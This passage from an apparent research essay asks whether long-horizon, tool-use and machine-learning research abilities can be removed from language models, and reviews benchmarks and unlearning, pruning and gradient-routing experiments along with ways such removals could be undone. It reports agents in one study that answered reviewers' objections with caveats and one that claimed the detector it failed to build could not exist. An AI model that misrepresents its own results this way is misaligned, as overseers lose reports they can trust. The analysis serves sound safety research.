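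A task's length can therefore cause failures that no single step would reveal, which is evidence against treating a long task as a chain of independent short ones. But written reasoning, which fixed the problem, is a general skill that also helps with a page of mathematics or a small bug, so removing it to bring the problem back would do damage well beyond long tasks. The experiment is also limited because adding up numbers is far simpler than running a project, where the model has to decide what the next step should be.

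### Could a removal hurt only long tasks?

All the calculations so far assume that a removal lowers the horizon and leaves the slope of the curve, β, unchanged. A removal might instead make the curve steeper, by damaging something that matters only in long tasks. For example, if the horizon dropped from 240 minutes to 34 and β rose from 0.58 to 1.5, success on ten-minute tasks could stay at 87% while success on four-hour tasks fell to 5%. Success on one-hour tasks would still fall from 69% to 30%, but many customers might accept that. A slope of 1.5 would be unusual, though. Among the five leading models that Zhao analysed on METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had the steepest slope, at 1.11.

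Some evidence suggests that agents have a distinct weakness that such a removal could exploit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge for single steps. People's success rates also fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

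The way models have improved, however, suggests that planning is not a separate faculty. In the reanalysis that changed Ord's mind, the shape of the curve hardly changed from one generation of models to the next, and progress came from a lower failure rate at all task lengths. Similarly, in OpenAI's figures, the odds of success rose between March and October by a factor of 2.9 on the two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6 on the four-to-eight-hour ones. If planning were separate, one might expect it to have improved on its own at some point. This is only indirect evidence, because removing a capability need not reverse the process by which training produced it.

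This kind of removal would most likely target memory over a long task, recovery from errors, and persistence. Memory seems hard to do without, because a model needs it to compare clauses at opposite ends of a contract or to rename a function that forty files use. A customer may ask for either in a single sentence. Error recovery matters even in a ten-minute bug fix, since the first attempt often fails its test and the model has to work out why.

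Persistence is the part of long-horizon planning that a developer could most plausibly remove with little effect on short tasks, because they seldom require it. For example, a developer could train a model to stop after 50 actions and hand the work back. But this would change the model's readiness to continue more than its ability, and a simple program that prompts the model to continue might be enough to undo the change.

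If a removal leaves short-task skills intact, a person or an ordinary program can still supply part of the missing coordination by dividing a project into short pieces and checking each one. Suppose a four-hour project splits into 24 ten-minute pieces, each with an 87% chance of success, and the user allows three attempts at each. The whole project would succeed more than 90% of the time if the checks caught every failure and the attempts were independent. In practice, attempts are far from independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's attempts at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. Many projects are also hard to divide, and someone who can divide them well is already doing much of the planning.

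A developer who wants to block only long tasks could also cap how long a session runs or how much text the model can take in at once. Either cap leaves the weights unchanged, so the success rate on short tasks stays the same. But an agent may finish four hours of human work in a few minutes, so a time limit would have to be very tight, and a text limit would also block anyone who wants a summary of a long report. Users could get around either cap by saving their notes and opening a new session. Like other restrictions, a cap would not stop someone who stole the weights.

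### Horizon measurement in late 2026

Testing such a removal would require reliable horizon estimates, which have become harder to obtain as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set, which now has 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the task set provided little evidence of where its ability ended.

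METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found continued exponential gains where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update.

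An agent's success can depend as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of only about two hours, which supports him on the horizon's length.

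A developer could therefore find that the same removal has quite different effects on METR's tasks and on its own staff's work. For the most capable models, the starting horizon may be too uncertain for the developer to tell whether a removal has cut it tenfold. Damage to performance on ten-minute tasks would be much easier to measure, because there are plenty of them and a computer can score the results.

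## What tool use and machine learning research are made of

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not the abilities it uses to finish them. If those abilities are mostly general, as the second premise holds, then breaking tool use and machine learning research into their component abilities should reveal only a few that other work doesn't need.

### The parts of tool use

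A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request that another program carries out. Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel will arrive before Friday. The model writes the name of the carrier's tracking service and the parcel number in a fixed format. A program recognises the format, contacts the carrier and pastes the reply into the model's text: "Scheduled for Thursday, held at depot, address incomplete." The model then has to infer that the Thursday delivery date is no longer valid and ask the customer for the full address.

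To look up a customer's parcel with a carrier's tool, a model needs to know the call format, which is a fixed layout. It also needs knowledge of the particular tool, such as that this carrier calls a parcel number a "consignment reference" and writes the month before the day. The rest is judgement, which here means looking the parcel up instead of guessing and working out what the reply means for the customer.

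Tool-call formats and facts about tools are easy to restore after removal, because a paragraph in the prompt can describe the format and the tool's documentation supplies the facts. Judgement is much harder to restore, but a model also needs it when a user pastes in a lease and asks whether she can end it early. The model has to determine which clause applies and whether the lease answers the question at all.

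*Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) presents ToolDelete, a method intended to make models forget individual tools, for instance because a tool is insecure or its provider has withdrawn it. Qiu and colleagues call ToolDelete the first unlearning framework designed to remove a specific skill. The method starts with a model trained to call many tools. It trains the model to respond to requests for the unwanted tools as it did before any tool training, and continues training it on the other tools. A correction to the model's weights protects its general abilities.

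The model's score on the deleted tools fell from 75.7 to about 30, while its scores on the other tools and on general tests hardly changed, so knowledge of a single tool looks separable. But Cheng and Amiri also trained a comparison model to use only the tools they kept, and it still scored 38.5 on the deleted ones, about half the original model's score. Some of those tools may have appeared in its pretraining text, but much of the score probably reflects skill that carried over from other tools. ToolDelete pushed the score below that level, so it may have taught the model to avoid the deleted tools as well as to forget them. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the experiments did not test whether attackers could restore the model's ability to use the deleted tools.

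Forgetting tool use is very different from forgetting one tool, because a developer would have to make the model fail even with tools it has never seen. The model's ability to read instructions and judge results helps it use those unfamiliar tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) demonstrates that an agent can also use tools to look up facts that unlearning has erased from its weights.

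### One research task, step by step

Machine learning research has more parts than tool use, but one small task involves most of them. The researcher starts with a program that trains a small language model and has to make the program run faster without making the model worse.

The researcher starts by reading the code and running a profiler, a tool that records how long each part of a program takes. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds, and the chip spends 40 of them waiting for text to load. Perhaps the program fetches each batch of text only after finishing the last one. The researcher edits the code to fetch the next batch early and runs it again. Eliminating the wait would cut the step to 60 milliseconds, so this change can make the program at most 100/60, or about 1.67, times as fast.

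The next change, storing numbers with fewer digits, seems to save 2 milliseconds. But step times vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. If the researcher runs each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/n) milliseconds. For a 2-millisecond saving to be twice the standard error, n must be 18, which means 36 runs in all. The researcher has to decide whether to do those runs or use the time to try a bolder idea.

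| Step | Competence | Who else needs it | Specific to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Following a program's logic | Anyone who maintains software | How a training program is usually laid out |
| Profile it | Finding where the time goes | Game and database developers | Which operations tend to leave a chip idle |
| Form a hypothesis | Explaining an observation | Mechanics, doctors, detectives | The common causes of slow training |
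| Edit | Writing correct code | All programmers | Names and quirks of the software libraries |
| Run | Operating computers and fixing crashes | System administrators | How much memory a model of a given size needs |
| Interpret noisy results | Statistics | Pollsters, medical researchers | How far results vary with a model's random starting weights |
| Decide what to try next | Weighing cost against likely gain | Engineers, managers, investigators | Which ideas other researchers have already tried |

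Most of what the last column lists is in public manuals, papers and code, and a model can check much of it by running programs. The second column contains nothing that only machine learning researchers need. The table is a judgement and may be incomplete, because a person can have every competence in it and still be a poor researcher.

### Where models succeed and where they fail

Researchers have tested AI agents on this kind of work for several years, including with three benchmarks that fix the goal in advance. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. In PaperBench, agents have to reproduce the results of published papers from scratch.

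Anthropic gives each new model a version of the speed-up task, also with a fixed goal. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A 52-fold gain is possible only if at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable, and Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The more informative comparison with the human suggests that models can now do the whole loop from profiling to interpretation when a computer can score the result.

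Agents can also choose the experiments if the score is clear enough. Anthropic gave a team of agents the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

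Agents did far worse without a clear score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has drifted from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers behind the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

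The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and traced the repeated crashes of four rented machines to a missing system directory. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' difficulties began when early results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about two days, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to any of them, although 110 hours remained. It then argued that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and many of the objections matched those the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead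 of redesigning the experiments. They also exceeded the page limit and left more than half of the money unspent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated the second project and failed in similar ways, except that it used up its whole budget in just over two days. The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

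The failures mostly support the second premise. Forgetting instructions, misjudging the time available and persisting with a failing approach would also spoil a house renovation or a fraud investigation. Judging what deserves publication is a more specialised skill, but historians and chemists need it too. However, a similar setup with an earlier Claude model had built and released an iPhone app on its own. A model can evidently do ordinary software work well while failing at open-ended research, which is roughly the combination a developer would want removal to produce.

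### A common factor in test scores

If both capabilities draw on general competences, a model's scores on ordinary tests should predict how well it performs as an agent. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other abilities. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

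They then predicted performance on other tasks with the formula

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ βᵀS + α

Here E is a model's error rate on the new task, and σ⁻¹ converts it into log-odds. S lists the model's values on the three components, and the researchers fit the constants β and α to models whose results they already know. For two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict the performance of stronger ones. The predictions were accurate for GPT-4 on both collections and for Claude 2 on AgentBench. The programming test had a large weight in the predictions for both collections. None of the tests behind S requires a model to act over many rounds, so these results leave little for a separate agentic ability to explain. But this check involved only two strong models, both from 2023, before developers trained models so heavily for agentic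 work.

The common factor is weaker in later data. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the first component accounts for about half the variation in a larger and harder set of tests. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, is high for models that are good at office work, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. Two models with similar general ability can therefore differ in agentic skill, which counts somewhat against the second premise. Epoch AI attributes the difference to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

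In another analysis, Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. These correlations overstate the common factor, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI says this effect helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons. According to a reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's combined capability index, single tests typically explained 62% of the variation in METR's horizons, and the index explained more. At most 13 models had results on both METR's tasks and any one of those tests.

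### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Scores on two abilities can rise together across models even if the abilities share no weights. Suppose ability A sits in one half of a model's weights and ability B in the other half, and companies with more money train both halves better. If differences in spending give each score a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to each, the correlation across models is 10²/(10² + 3²) = 0.92. A developer could still destroy A without affecting B by deleting the half of the weights that holds A.

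Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want all the abilities. Test scores would look much the same in both. The second component and companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries are slight evidence for the contingent world, where removing an ability would be easier.

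Abilities can be correlated across models without sharing machinery. Models that know more about everything else presumably know more medicine too, yet Rathi and Radford removed most medical knowledge from a model with little damage outside biology. Comparing different models cannot show whether agentic skill could be removed with as little damage. Finding out requires damaging the skill in one model and measuring what else gets worse.

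### Skills in combination

Even if every part of agentic work is general, a developer might still be able to leave coding, statistics and planning in place and remove only the ability to use them together for machine learning research. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that data filtering could do this.

In their theory, understanding any piece of text requires a random handful of basic skills. A reader told that councillors refused protesters a permit because "they" feared violence needs grammar to see that the word could mean either group, and knowledge of the world to choose the councillors. Arora and Goyal measure competence by the share of multiple-choice questions about such texts that a model answers correctly. They connect it to training through a known regularity in a model's prediction error:

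L = A + B/N^0.34 + C/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B and C are constants. The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can reduce. The other two terms are the model's error, and they roughly halve when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal prove that, under their assumptions, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

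Training text cannot contain examples of every combination of skills, because there are about 416 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000. A model that handles even a tenth of these combinations must have learned to combine skills it never saw together. If models can do this, deleting every document that combines programming, statistics and experimental design would not reliably stop a model from combining them.

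The theory concerns reading rather than acting, and its result is an average over random combinations, so a particular combination could still be unusually hard to learn without examples. It also applies to what a model learns from data, and does not rule out training a finished model to fail at tasks that combine certain skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents learned skills as points in a network. A model can perform a composite task if a path connects each pair of skills the task needs. In principle a developer could cut the connections and keep the skills, but a dense network has many paths between any two points, and other tasks depend on those paths.

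Removing one component skill would be more reliable than removing the combination. In the example with 10,000 skills, each skill belongs to only one in 2,500 of the four-way combinations, so losing a rarely used skill would do little harm. Losing the ability to debug would do much more, because real work constantly requires it. Removing machine learning research ability with little harm to other abilities therefore requires finding a skill that the research depends on and hardly anything else uses.

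### Parts that might be specialised enough

Research judgement is an obvious candidate for removal, because models are already much weaker at it than at engineering. Anthropic also reports large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals, and says that great research judgement may not come from more computing power and data. If so, a developer might only have to preserve the existing gap.

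But the gap may be closing as models improve. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time. The rise from one model to the next suggests that models' judgement is improving, though the test is weak evidence about whether it is better than people's.

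Deleting judgement would also leave much of the risk in place, because it would make full automation harder but do less to prevent models from accelerating research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. If a model did 90% of the work without taking any human time, a researcher who did the remaining 10% could direct up to ten times as much research.

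Knowledge of how to train very large models looks more like weapons knowledge, such as the H5N1 mutations, than like debugging when judged by the four conditions for a separable target. Only a few companies run a single training job on tens of thousands of chips, where hardware faults are routine and settings that worked in a small run can ruin a large one. These companies publish only part of what they learn, and ordinary users never need it. A model cannot easily rediscover it because each experiment requires an enormous training run. Removing it would hinder a newcomer who had the chips but not the experience. It would do little to stop an established AI company, which could put its own notes in the prompt, and it would not affect research on small models.

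Chip-level programming means writing the short programs, called kernels, that control how a chip moves numbers through its memory and multiplies them. Few programmers write kernels, and the text about them is full of distinctive terms that a filter could find. Graphics and scientific simulation need kernels too, but a developer might accept some loss of ability in those areas. Keeping the skill out of a model would be harder, because a computer can check in seconds whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. A model without the specialist tricks could read the chip's manual, time its own attempts and rediscover many of the tricks.

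## Experiments that tried to remove a skill

Researchers who try to remove a skill usually choose programming, because it is harmless, has plenty of data, and is close enough to machine learning engineering to be informative. Several of these experiments succeeded by their own measures, which makes them the strongest evidence against the four-premise argument. How strong this evidence is depends on which abilities the researchers tried to retain, whether the skill was gone or only blocked, and how well results from small models apply to frontier agents.

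### Pruning the neurons that code uses

Pruning means setting chosen parts of a trained network to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to remove coding ability from four families of models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They pruned neurons, the small units inside each layer, which respond strongly to some inputs and stay near zero for the rest. Each neuron n received a score:

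score(n) = I(code, n) / (I(text, n) + ε)

Pochinkov and Schoots scored each neuron as I(code) / (I(general text) + ε), where I is the neuron's average absolute activity on a dataset and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, and one that is equally active on both scores about 1. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores in case other neurons had taken over the deleted neurons' function, and repeated this until no neurons remained.

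The largest model from Meta's OPT family lost about 35% of its accuracy at predicting code by the time it had lost 5% on general text. When it had lost 80% on code, it had lost 20% on general text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, had doubled on general text when it had risen 64-fold on code.

Coding can therefore be partly separated from general text, but not without measurable loss. The lighter cut leaves about two thirds of the accuracy on code, and few customers would accept the damage from the heavier one. Pochinkov and Schoots got worse separation when they tried to remove Python and keep code in general.

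Separability also depended on how the developer trained the model. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons so that the network cannot rely too much on any one, while Pythia was trained without it. In versions with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 points for OPT and 46.2 for Pythia. A developer who planned for removal could perhaps train a model whose skills are easier to separate.

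Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining would restore the skill. They also leave open whether pruning removed an understanding of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

A later test included a more closely related skill among those to be kept. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, applied the same pruning method to four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. It removed grade-school mathematics and kept Python, but when they tried to remove Python and keep mathematics, the output became nonsense after they had pruned just 0.01% of the neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons. With so few pruned, it is also possible that the method happened to remove a few neurons that the whole model depends on.

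### Blocking a skill inside the network

Li and colleagues report much better results for their own method, Key Space Detection. They feed the model examples of the unwanted skill and record the activity of the neurons in a layer as a list of numbers. For each number, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ across the examples. The ranges μ ± ασ define a box, whose size is set by the constant α. If a new request produces activity inside the box, the model stops and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of one model with 8 billion parameters, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly all the mathematics questions and no programming questions.

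In most tests, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and on MMLU fell by less than 10%. These figures do not refute the first premise, because the method classifies the model's internal activity instead of its text, which restricts the skill without removing it. The classifier also detects a type of question rather than every use of the skill, so a request to plan a delivery route might need the same arithmetic and go undetected.

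Their other method, Neuron Adjust, interferes with the computation itself. It describes the input to each neuron by two bell curves, one for the unwanted skill (mean μ_f, standard deviation σ_f) and one for the retained skill (μ_r, σ_r). When a value v looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method replaces it, with a probability of at least one half, by

v′ = μ_r − σ_r(v − μ_f)/σ_f

For example, a value two standard deviations above the unwanted skill's mean becomes a value two standard deviations below the retained skill's mean. The method weakened mathematics and programming with little effect on MMLU. But when Li and colleagues used it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in at least one of the other languages also got significantly worse.

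Neuron Adjust also works only while the model runs and does not change the stored weights. Li and colleagues did not test recovery for either method, and they report the best of three runs for each experiment. They acknowledge that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it would need a finer analysis.

### Unlearning Python in small models

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most serious attempt to remove a skill permanently, in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They tried to remove Python from models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and retrained each model on Python before measuring the result. Almost all of the dozens of techniques they tried made the model bad at predicting Python, but retraining typically restored the ability at once.

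They think that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant. Once a circuit is inactive, the training algorithm can no longer find it and erase it. Their method therefore keeps waking the skill up:

1. Copy the model and train the copy on Python, so that dormant circuits become active again.
2. Calculate how each weight in the copy should change to make its predictions of Python worse.
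3. Scale these changes to a fixed overall size, so that unlearning does not slow down.
4. Discard the change to any weight where it would make predictions of ordinary text worse.
5. Apply the remaining changes to the original model, and repeat.

Sondej and colleagues' unlearning method changes a weight only when unlearning and better predictions of ordinary text require moving it in the same direction. For example, if unlearning would increase two weights and decrease a third, but better predictions require increasing all three, the method changes only the first two. They found that this selection accounted for most of their improvement over an earlier method.

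Runs were rejected if the prediction error on Wikipedia text rose by more than 0.05. In one comparison, the smallest model's error on Python was still 8.51 after 600 rounds of unlearning and 300 of retraining, which corresponds to choosing between about 5,000 equally likely tokens. Without the scaling in step 3, the error was 4.80, which corresponds to choosing between about 120.

This is evidence that a skill can be removed, because the damage survived retraining and the model still predicted encyclopedia articles well. However, predicting encyclopedia articles requires few of the abilities that programming does. The Python experiment did not test other programming languages, mathematics or logical reasoning, so a method that destroyed all of them could have passed. The retraining was also brief and of fixed length, so the experiment does not show how much more retraining an attacker would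 need to restore the skill.

Sondej and colleagues also found that deleting individual weights worked much better than deleting whole neurons. Some of the collateral damage in the pruning experiments may therefore come from a coarse method, and a more precise one might separate skills that pruning could not.

### When forgetting spreads to other tasks

A developer who trains a model to fail at a set of examples wants it to fail at every other example of the same skill, and at nothing else. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, found that neither can be relied on. They used 21 tasks in which a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chooses between two answers. They first trained the model on the correct answers to a task, then on random ones, and measured how much it forgot:

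forget ratio = (accuracy after learning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after learning − 50%)

A fall from 90% to 70% gives a ratio of 0.5, and a fall to 50%, which is chance, gives a ratio of 1.

The model learned to answer the training questions almost at random, but its accuracy on new questions depended on the task. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell to 50% on one test, while accuracy on easy science questions was still 86%. Training on random answers to science questions often didn't reduce accuracy on other science questions but ruined the model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On many tasks, accuracy fell more after training on random answers to some other task than after training on random answers to the task itself.

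A task's difficulty did not predict how well the model forgot it. Tasks whose questions produced more varied internal activity were somewhat harder to forget, and Zhang and colleagues take this variety as a sign of a broader task. If the pattern extends beyond quizzes, agentic capability would probably be harder to remove than a narrow skill, because a single project may involve reading contracts, querying databases and fixing software.

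Forgetting was also shallow, in that the model still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones internally but no longer used the distinction when it answered. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two apart using the model's internal activity. The probe worked about as well after forgetting as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random.

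Random answers are a crude way to make a model forget, and later methods are more selective. Two-choice quizzes are also a poor substitute for an agent's work. Even so, the forgetting also spread unevenly in two other models, so a good score on the retained tests is evidence only about the abilities those tests cover.

### Skills that build on other skills

Two properties of neural networks help explain these results. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied both in *On the creation of narrow AI*, a paper on how to build a model that is good at one thing and little else.

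The first property is that some skills depend on simpler ones. In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether a string of zeros and ones had an odd or even number of ones at certain positions, without being told which positions mattered. Some problems were combinations of simpler ones. Networks learned the combined problems much faster when they also trained on the simpler ones, and sometimes couldn't learn them otherwise.

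If three positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. If six matter, there are about 15.9 million, and a network that has found five of the six still does no better than chance, so it gets hardly any sign that it is close. But a network that has already solved two three-position problems only has to combine their answers.

If research skill builds on programming and statistics in a similar way, a model has to learn those first, and a developer cannot withhold them without damaging the model's ordinary work. This dependence makes research skill easier to recover more than it makes removal harmful. A developer could perhaps delete research skill and leave the simpler skills intact, but those skills would then make it easier for the model to relearn what was deleted.

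Second, pruning often can't remove a skill cleanly, because skills share neurons. Deleting every neuron that a skill uses damages other skills, while deleting only its specialised neurons leaves some of the skill behind. Michaud and colleagues still found that pruning could work better for making a narrow model than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They also tried an extra training penalty that pushes the wanted skill into parts of the network that survive pruning. So the overlap between skills partly depends on training, and developers may be able to reduce it.

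### Localisation step by step

Localisation is meant to prevent this overlap from the start. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add neurons to certain layers of an untrained model. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, they let the training algorithm adjust the added neurons but limit or reverse its adjustments to the original neurons in those layers. After training, they delete the added neurons and train the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

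Localisation's main advantage over data filtering is that it can cope with missing labels. Once the extra neurons contain something useful about a subject, they also help to predict unlabelled text on that subject. This leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to correct, so training pushes it less to learn the subject. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, localisation removed more than filtering did, but performance on the other stories suffered.

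They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters, using only 20 labelled tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the prediction error on both biology text (by 1.69) and ordinary educational text (by 1.94). After 32 steps of repair and a little retraining on two biology examples, the error was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Biology was harmed more, as intended, but an increase of 0.18 makes the model only about a fifth more uncertain about each token.

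*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version of the method called selective gradient masking. This version reserves some of the existing weights and treats text in one of three ways.

| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Only the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
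| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |

Training on safe text teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. When the developer later sets those weights to zero, the model should lose the target skill and otherwise keep working.

In the first experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. They reserved for Spanish one of 32 attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block of layers. To imitate a poor classifier, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. About 0.7% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled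 text had leaked into the other weights. With data filtering, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million tokens.

The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It is the best test in any of these studies of how removal affects closely related subjects, because Shilov and colleagues also measured performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They compared their method with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad filter that also removed articles on the related subjects. The localised model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the broadly filtered model and worse than the narrowly filtered one.

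Retraining took 350 steps to restore the model's ability in biology, the same number as after broad filtering and seven times as many as after a leading unlearning method. The model needed only 5 to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance as an ordinary model.

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. The first, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, adds small modules to every feed-forward block of the network, one for each restricted subject. A central module learns general knowledge and is always active, and the developer can switch the others on or off separately. One model could then serve several groups of users with different permissions. But if training randomly activates the extra modules too often, they interfere with the central one.

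*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) moves localisation to post-training. The method freezes a finished model and sends selected updates into adapters, which are small sets of weights added to it. The experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and one with 32 billion for training on examples. Earlier work on gradient routing had used at most 5 billion. The method targets unintended behaviour rather than a general skill.

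### How much the successes prove

| Experiment | Closest retained ability tested | Was the target gone or blocked? | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning of code (Pochinkov and Schoots) | General text without most of its code | Partly deleted, with no test of recovery | 6.9 billion |
| Key Space Detection for Python (Li and colleagues) | Grade-school mathematics | Blocked | 70 billion |
| Unlearning of Python (Sondej and colleagues) | Encyclopedia text | Still weak after brief retraining | 1 billion |
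| Random answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Other two-choice tasks | Often blocked, with the answers still readable inside | 7 billion |
| Localisation of biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, chemistry and the environment | Gone to about the same degree as after filtering | 254 million |

The experiment with the largest model blocked its target instead of removing it. The experiment that did best at preserving closely related abilities and resisting recovery of what it removed targeted knowledge of a subject, which is easier to remove than a skill. For machine learning engineering, the closely related abilities would be ordinary software work, statistics and data analysis. None of these studies removed programming and then tested whether the model could still follow a logical argument or find an error in a budget.

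Using small models also limited what the researchers could measure. A model with 14 million parameters can't write a useful program, so its Python ability amounts to predicting the next token of existing code. Much of that prediction depends on punctuation, common names and standard phrases, and a developer may be able to remove knowledge of these without affecting the reasoning needed to write a working program. A frontier model that had lost this knowledge could still read a Python manual and apply what it knows about other languages. ToolDelete had a similar problem, since a model could use many tools that weren't in its tool training.

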